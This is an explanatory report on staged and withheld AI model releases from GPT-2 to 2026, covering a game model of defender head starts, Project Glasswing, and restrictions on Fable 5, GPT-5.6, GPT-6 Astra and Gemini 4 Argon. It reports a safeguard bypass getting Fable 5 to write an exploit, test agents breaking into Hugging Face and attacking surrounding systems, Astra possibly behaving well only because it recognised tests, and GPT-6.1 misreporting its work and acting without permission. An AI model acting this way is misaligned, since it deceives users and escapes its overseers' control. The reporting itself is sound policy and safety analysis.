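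By November, the case for release looked stronger. Readers gave the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version already public, so OpenAI thought publishing it would add little risk. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it admitted it could not know of every threat.

Two other findings weighed against release. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had never specified how much misuse, or how weak a detector, would have stopped the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions it mentioned in August ever came close to being met.

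Other organisations had released larger models by then, which made withholding GPT-2 less useful. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

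The lack of known misuse does not show that staging made GPT-2 safer, because the model might have done just as little harm if OpenAI had published it all at once. The clearer benefits were the partners' research and the example set for other developers. The Allen Institute and the AI company Hugging Face adopted similar approaches for their own models.

### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

Six years later, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected a sudden jump in AI, a view it now considered outdated.

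Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and took part in the discussions about the release, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan reported that Brundage wrote on X that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked the company. Brundage said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump.

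Records from 2019 support Brundage's description of the method. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that staged release leaves time between steps to analyse risks and benefits as the models get larger. Staged release was therefore a plan for learning gradually, though OpenAI can still fairly argue that GPT-2 turned out to need less caution than it received.

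In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 model immediately, when nobody knew what effect it would have. The effect turned out to be negligible, but he thinks this is clear only in hindsight. He argues that the point of releasing a model gradually is to test predictions about its effects while the developer can still turn it off. OpenAI had only part of that protection with GPT-2, because it could withhold the next version but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

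The dispute matters because it affects how cautious a company is with later releases. If OpenAI sees the staged release of GPT-2 as a mistake, it may demand much stronger evidence of danger before it slows down again, which is what worried Brundage. But the harmless outcome is no argument against taking the same precaution again if OpenAI sees it as a modest step against an uncertain risk.

### From closed to open

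Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, later placed staged release on a scale with six levels.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See at most a description or selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Do more over time | GPT-2 during 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own website or app | ChatGPT |
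| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify a copy of the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also study the training data, code and other components | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

More open levels of release let outsiders examine a model more thoroughly but give the developer less control over how people use it. Staged release is unlike the other levels because it is a way of moving between them.

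Staged release does not always go to plan. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before it published the weights. Solaiman recounts that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. A staged release therefore depends on good security for as long as the developer wants to choose whether and when to release the model more widely.

Publishing the weights is the one step a developer cannot reverse, so a trial beforehand is especially valuable. Few developers seem to hold one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports for 16 prominent open models or model families. None mentioned staged deployment, though some developers may have held a trial without reporting it.

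*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains how a developer can keep the ability to change its mind about a release. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from removing those limits or building a copy without them.

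By this definition, GPT-2 was not an example of structured access. OpenAI chose which information to disclose, and people could do what they liked with it. Restricting the model's size was also a crude way to limit harm, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Microsoft researchers had a similar problem with their chatbot DialoGPT. They published the model without its text-generation code, so people either could not use it or found substitute code online and could use it without limits.

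GPT-3's release was closer to Shevlane's idea. From June 2020, OpenAI gave approved developers access through its own servers. It allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could monitor users and cut them off. After two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Real use had revealed what its forecasts missed, and it could still change the rules in response.

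### Fewer people exposed to each fault

The simplest benefit of a staged release is that a fault reaches fewer people before the developer repairs it. Suppose again that a fault occurs once in every million uses and that a full launch would bring 100 million uses a day. Suppose also that the developer recognises the fault after ten failures and then takes three days to repair it.

With a full launch, the ten failures occur within two and a half hours, and another 300 occur during the repair, for a total of 310. If the developer first opens the model to a group that accounts for 1% of that use, one failure occurs a day. The developer then needs ten days to recognise the fault, but only three more failures occur during the repair, for a total of 13.

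Staged release prevents most of the failures that would otherwise occur during the repair, but not the ten that the developer needed to see. It is therefore inadequate for a fault where even one failure would be unacceptable.

A small first group is also likely to miss rare faults. Over 30 days, the group in this example would use the model 30 million times. If nothing went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 10 million by the rule of three, or ten failures a day after a full launch. A developer can reduce this problem by adding intermediate stages, say at 10% and then 30% of full use, and watching for new faults at each.

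### A head start for defenders

Staged release can also reduce harm from a model that works as intended. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer should give such a model to both groups at once, to defenders first, or to neither.

One paper models the release decision as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing a window, the number of weekly rounds during which only the defender has the new model. The attacker keeps using the previous model until the window closes. A window of zero is an ordinary public launch. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides.

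The defender and the attacker then race over each software flaw. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Each side attempts one step per round. A step that has probability *p* of succeeding in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average, so each side's average total time is the sum of the averages for its steps.

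With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the estimated chance of success per round is 0.31 for detecting a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping always succeeds and takes one round. If both sides have this model, the average times are:

attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

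The attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch. With the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's chances are only 0.22 for detection and 0.14 for the exploit:

attacker, one model behind: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds

The same calculation for a defender using Opus 4.6 gives 13.2 rounds, which makes it possible to compare all three policies.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Who is ahead |
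|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it doubles the attacker's lead. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. These are averages for a single flaw, so the attacker will still sometimes finish first.

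Machines are still vulnerable after a patch ships, until people install it. In the game, about 11% of machines receive the patch each week, so full coverage takes nine weeks. Meanwhile, the attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find what the patch fixed, and use that to write an exploit. A head start can therefore still help the defender after the patch ships.

To find the best window, Landolt and colleagues solved the full game for every window of up to 48 rounds, subtracting a penalty for each round the developer withheld the model from the public. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 rounds with one flaw and 24 rounds (about five and a half months) with two. With two flaws, the 24-round window reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public launch.

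The success rates are uncertain, so the researchers also drew 150 random sets of plausible rates for each of four successive model upgrades. Giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80–95% of the draws. The share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview, which had improved most at writing exploits.

### What the game leaves out

The researchers estimated the success rates rather than measuring them. They gave benchmark results and other evidence to five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and averaged their estimates. All five were GPT-5.1 with different instructions, so they may share errors that random draws around their estimates cannot reveal.

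The game is also much simpler than reality. The defender sees everything the attacker does, the attacker cares only about causing damage, and there are never more than three flaws. The result also depends on the assumption that defenders must complete more steps than attackers. That assumption is realistic, but the game does not test it.

The preference for having a window is more reliable than the window's estimated length, which depends on the cost of delay. The researchers had no public data on that cost, so they chose a value at which the decision was not trivial. A higher cost would shorten the window.

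In this game, the model is only a tool that never cheats, deceives its user or acts on its own. The results therefore support early access as a protection against misuse, but not against a misbehaving model. Giving a misbehaving model to defenders first could even put it inside the systems that most need protection.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing and gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the programme began with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

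Mozilla had the clearest success. Landolt and colleagues report that it found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla closely resembles the defender in the game because it controls its own code and can write, test and ship a fix itself.

Many open-source projects are not. Anthropic itself scans important open-source software, reports flaws to the maintainers, and publishes a ledger of the results, which lets outsiders follow progress. The May figures in the table are Anthropic's, from a copy posted by the security site Openwall (2026). The September figures come from the security company VulnCheck. The November figures come from Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security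 Issues* (2026).

| 2026 | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| Early November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The number of reports more than doubled between September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The number of recorded fixes then nearly tripled within a month. Maintainers may have caught up quickly, or Anthropic may have been late to record their earlier fixes.

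VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a harsher comparison, between the 217 fixes and all 37,966 findings in Anthropic's count. But most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, so nobody outside Anthropic could have fixed them. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as well as most of the benefits a company like Mozilla would get.

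VulnCheck has stronger evidence for its argument that people are finding flaws faster than they are fixing them. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Maintainers then have to do some checking themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

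The game has no such review step. If checking a report took two weeks on average, the defender in the example would need 12.2 weeks instead of 10.2 to ship a patch, and the attacker would be ahead again even with the older model. In practice, the delay can be much longer because thousands of reports are waiting for the same few people.

It is also unclear how many attacks Glasswing has prevented. In August, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more flaws were being recorded than a year earlier, but that the number attackers exploited was not growing. Defenders may have been using their head start well. Alternatively, attackers may have had little use for so many new flaws, in which case a public launch might have done less damage than people feared.

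Anthropic widened the programme in June and merged it with another in October, creating three tiers of access. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports that experts still consider repair the bottleneck. A developer that stages a release to help defenders should therefore wait until repaired software reaches users before widening access. Finding many flaws is a poor reason to widen it, because attackers can still exploit flaws that defenders have found but not fixed.

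### Objections to staging

Early users tend to be more expert than the public, and a developer may prefer people who are likely to be helpful and discreet. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead, to cover a wider range of uses. A developer can also admit a random sample of ordinary customers alongside the experts. Neither method will reveal every use, as the paper acknowledges, so the developer has to keep monitoring how the model is used after the last stage.

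Staging also gives a few companies a great deal of power, because they decide who may use an important technology and when. Solaiman adds that these companies are mostly in Western countries, while their models affect people everywhere. Shevlane argues, however, that publishing a model does not necessarily spread power. It gives each person the freedom to use the model, but no say in how others use it. People who already have power may gain most from that freedom. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, but employees have little ability to monitor their employer.

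Shevlane's reply weakens the case for publishing everything, but it does not justify letting developers decide alone. He suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, while *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-2, it chose the partners, the stages and the grounds for stopping, so nobody outside the company could overrule it.

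Others may replicate a model before its staged release ends. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher announced he would publish his copy. Similarly, several people can find the same security flaw. VulnCheck noticed in June that maintainers had patched some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

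A temporary head start can be useful if it lasts long enough. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The 24-week window from the game would just fit into that gap, but not if a competitor released an equally capable model after two months. A developer with close rivals may therefore need their cooperation. OpenAI got some cooperation in 2019, when other groups that could build large models chose to withhold them for a time.

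Staged release also hinders outside researchers. Those without access cannot study the model, and those with early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. A neutral board would reduce that fear. Shevlane also suggests ways to allow deeper study without handing over the weights. A researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's internal activity, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would help with planned studies, but the researcher would still depend on the developer's permission and honesty, unlike someone with a copy of the weights.

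The last objection is that delay harms everyone who has to wait, including some defenders. A hospital outside the first group cannot use the new model to check its systems, while attackers may be using older models to look for flaws in them. Landolt and colleagues treat all defenders as one player, so their game leaves out this harm. They also warn that a developer weighs its own losses from delay, so it may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

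A developer can reduce the drawbacks of staged release by sharing a model's output before the model itself. DeepMind did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the virus's proteins without giving them access to the system. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models. Projects that sign up get the reports without access to the models, though they still have to find people to fix the flaws.

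## What happened when developers held back or withdrew models in 2026?

In 2026 the leading American developers held back models whose dangerous abilities they had already measured, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because nobody knew what people would do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a new model to selected users before releasing it to the public. A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a model it had just launched, and OpenAI cancelled another model shortly before its release. Most of these decisions were about hacking.

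### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, mainly companies that maintain critical infrastructure.

The public waited about two months for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so the delay gave it time to build protections it considered necessary for a public version.

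### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The ban applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

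The department used export controls, which governments normally apply to sensitive goods and technology sold abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the US has used such powers against a particular frontier model.

The department gave no details of its national security concern in the letter. According to Anthropic, officials said they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had written a report on the method. Its researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

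Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it was dangerous. The company tried the same tasks on less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

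Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those other public models already posed (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic also says the US government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

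The government still had some reason for caution. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a broader bypass could have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself wanted to restrict. In the first few days, officials may not have known how much Amazon's technique could bypass. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon, since "eventually a government takes you at your word".

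But the order did not fit that risk well, because it restricted only foreigners, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American. The reported bypass also cannot explain the ban on Mythos 5, which already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards and was available only to trusted partners.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern about national security. OpenAI had no similar dispute with the administration but soon faced restrictions too, so hostility to Anthropic was probably not the only reason.

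### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations, while the public version was still offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

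The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. When that classifier stops a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic also made promises about future models, which The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes as the condition for lifting the controls. Anthropic will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks to officials, let them test each fix independently and provide computing power for their research.

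The new classifier closed a real gap, but if Anthropic's comparisons are right, it did little to stop attackers, who could do the same things with other models. It also blocked more requests from legitimate users. Within days, some complained of restrictions on coding and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The promise of early access may matter more in the long run, because it could let officials raise such concerns before hundreds of millions of people depend on a model.

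### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. It set up a framework, voluntary for developers, that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Arguments inside the administration over how strict and how mandatory the reviews should be had delayed the order for weeks. Officials were still designing the framework when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6.

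The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

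OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not combine them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its highest risk level for cybersecurity. It also said that tests could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a further reason for a phased release.

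The preview began on 26 June with about 20 approved customers. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the lack of any law or oversight behind the government's choice of who could use a model.

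Thirteen days later, on 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone. The administration had approved the launch after more testing and meetings, according to an Axios report cited in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and that he called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

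Altman's comment is the best evidence that a US review improved a model in 2026, but he did not say what the changes were. They could have fixed serious weaknesses or merely adjusted which requests the classifiers blocked. OpenAI also planned to use the preview to check whether its safeguards hindered legitimate work, so some changes may have made the model less restrictive.

### What "Critical" means

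OpenAI's next restriction came from its own *Preparedness Framework*, under which it rates models by their ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

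- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

A Critical rating does not prevent OpenAI from releasing a model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards the model needs, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders have no vote. Google updated its own thresholds in April in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

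### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this conclusion on test results from the previous few days and on expert assessments, according to its paper *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights.

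OpenAI was already slowing down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. That run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not directly delay the first version.

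By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it could write exploits for known vulnerabilities. But Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

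Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model built an attack that, when the browser opened a web file, broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control. Sol had found the pieces of such attacks but had not put them together.

Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that Astra and its successor took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The tests ran with the models' safeguards switched off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access, so a real attack could be harder.

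OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities, which it considered the most dangerous part, to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through a separate programme for defenders.

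OpenAI admitted that limiting access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools would also prevent some agencies and businesses from strengthening their systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It warned that its new monitoring might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

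Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview for The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

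This decision differed from the earlier restrictions, which limited what people could do with a model that followed their instructions. GPT-6.1's faults could harm a user who had asked for nothing dangerous. Because the problem was the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, early access for security experts would not have helped much, and a capability threshold would not have caught the problem.

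The cancellation also fits the promise OpenAI made after its flattering GPT-4o update, to block launches over problems such as deception.

OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later, more capable models rather than repair GPT-6.1 for release. By mid-November the research group Epoch AI was comparing one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's latest model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI's next upgrade by a few weeks but did not stop the series. Comparing how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra deceive users or exceed their instructions would show whether those weeks were enough to fix the faults.

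### Gemini 4 Argon

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon but did not yet release it to the public (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Trusted cyber defenders got it first. Google planned to include paying software developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan next, but had not set a date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Google's own announcement described the model as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

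Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* justifies this kind of early access as a head start for important defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. That reason applies even if the developer has found no fault in its model.

On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access to Argon for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In the Gemini app, only subscribers to two paid plans got access, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google also extended Fairwind to hundreds more partners that day, so they got little or no head start with Argon.

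Thirteen days is far less than the roughly ten weeks that Landolt and colleagues estimated it takes to find a flaw and ship a patch. Some defenders are much faster, but Google's first group could probably fix only the easiest flaws in that time. Anthropic's two months with Mythos Preview were much closer to the estimate.

### Did holding back lead to fixes?

The table compares how long the restrictions lasted with what developers are known to have done in that time.

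| Model | Who held it back | Length of restriction | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About two months, until Fable 5 | Stronger safeguards for the public version |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, because of a US order | 19 days | A new classifier and promises to the government |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | 13 days | "Many changes", without public details |
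| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27 days from first warning to first release | Tighter security, more monitoring and more testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Permanent | No repaired version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 days | A head start for some defenders |

Astra is the best-documented case. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test behind the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

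The delay does not fully explain Astra's improvement. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed the model's pretraining. It is clearer that the extra weeks gave OpenAI time to improve isolation, widen monitoring and make further attempts to break the safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra even though its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Transformer points out that Astra was also remarkably good at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well in order to pass them. This makes its perfect result on the break-in test less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI added automatic monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, which is a sensible precaution but depends partly on the same written reasoning.

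### Did government review find anything?

The US government helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and the testers as a group found only limited jailbreaks. The bypass that led to the order came from Amazon. Government testers then re-examined the safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that the safeguards were strong. Altman's remarks suggest that officials may have found more in GPT-5.6, but neither side has identified a specific flaw.

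The reviews may still have been useful. A government may keep a serious finding secret to avoid helping attackers, and a developer may prepare more carefully when it expects a review. But outsiders cannot check whether either happened. The details of the federal process were still not public in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

During the dispute, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would have required the Commerce Department to explain in June why Amazon's finding justified withdrawing a product, and might have allowed a narrower response, such as a deadline for the repair.

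### Did competition shorten the wait?

Rival developers released models close together, but none is known to have ended a restriction early because of a competitor. GPT-5.6 came out eight days after Fable 5 returned, in the same week as updated models from Meta and SpaceX's AI division. But Altman had told staff in June that he hoped to release it generally a couple of weeks after the preview, so OpenAI roughly kept to its plan.

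Competition also did not prevent some costly delays. In August, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced its training pause a few days later anyway. It then gave up its October launch of GPT-6.1, the same month Google opened Argon to paying customers.

Rivals can also weaken the case for a restriction without putting commercial pressure on the developer. Anthropic's main argument for restoring Fable 5 was that competing models could already do what Amazon had shown. The same reasoning may explain why later restrictions on capable models were much shorter than the one on Mythos Preview, though the companies have not said so.

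All of these restrictions also depended on a company's willingness to wait. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Both problems could get worse as models improve.

### State laws and a shared limit

State laws require developers to disclose more about these decisions but mostly let developers make them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New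 York RAISE Act* (2026).

An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework when it released a model like Astra, though probably long after the launch.

At the end of November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers go further and agree on shared limits on capability. A company that waits cannot be sure its rivals will do the same, and such an agreement would address that weakness in the year's restrictions.

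The limits would need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer runs the model over a text of *n* tokens and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity during pretraining, long before experts could test the finished model's hacking ability.

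Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep using it to make its model more dangerous. The training OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone might have allowed it to continue.

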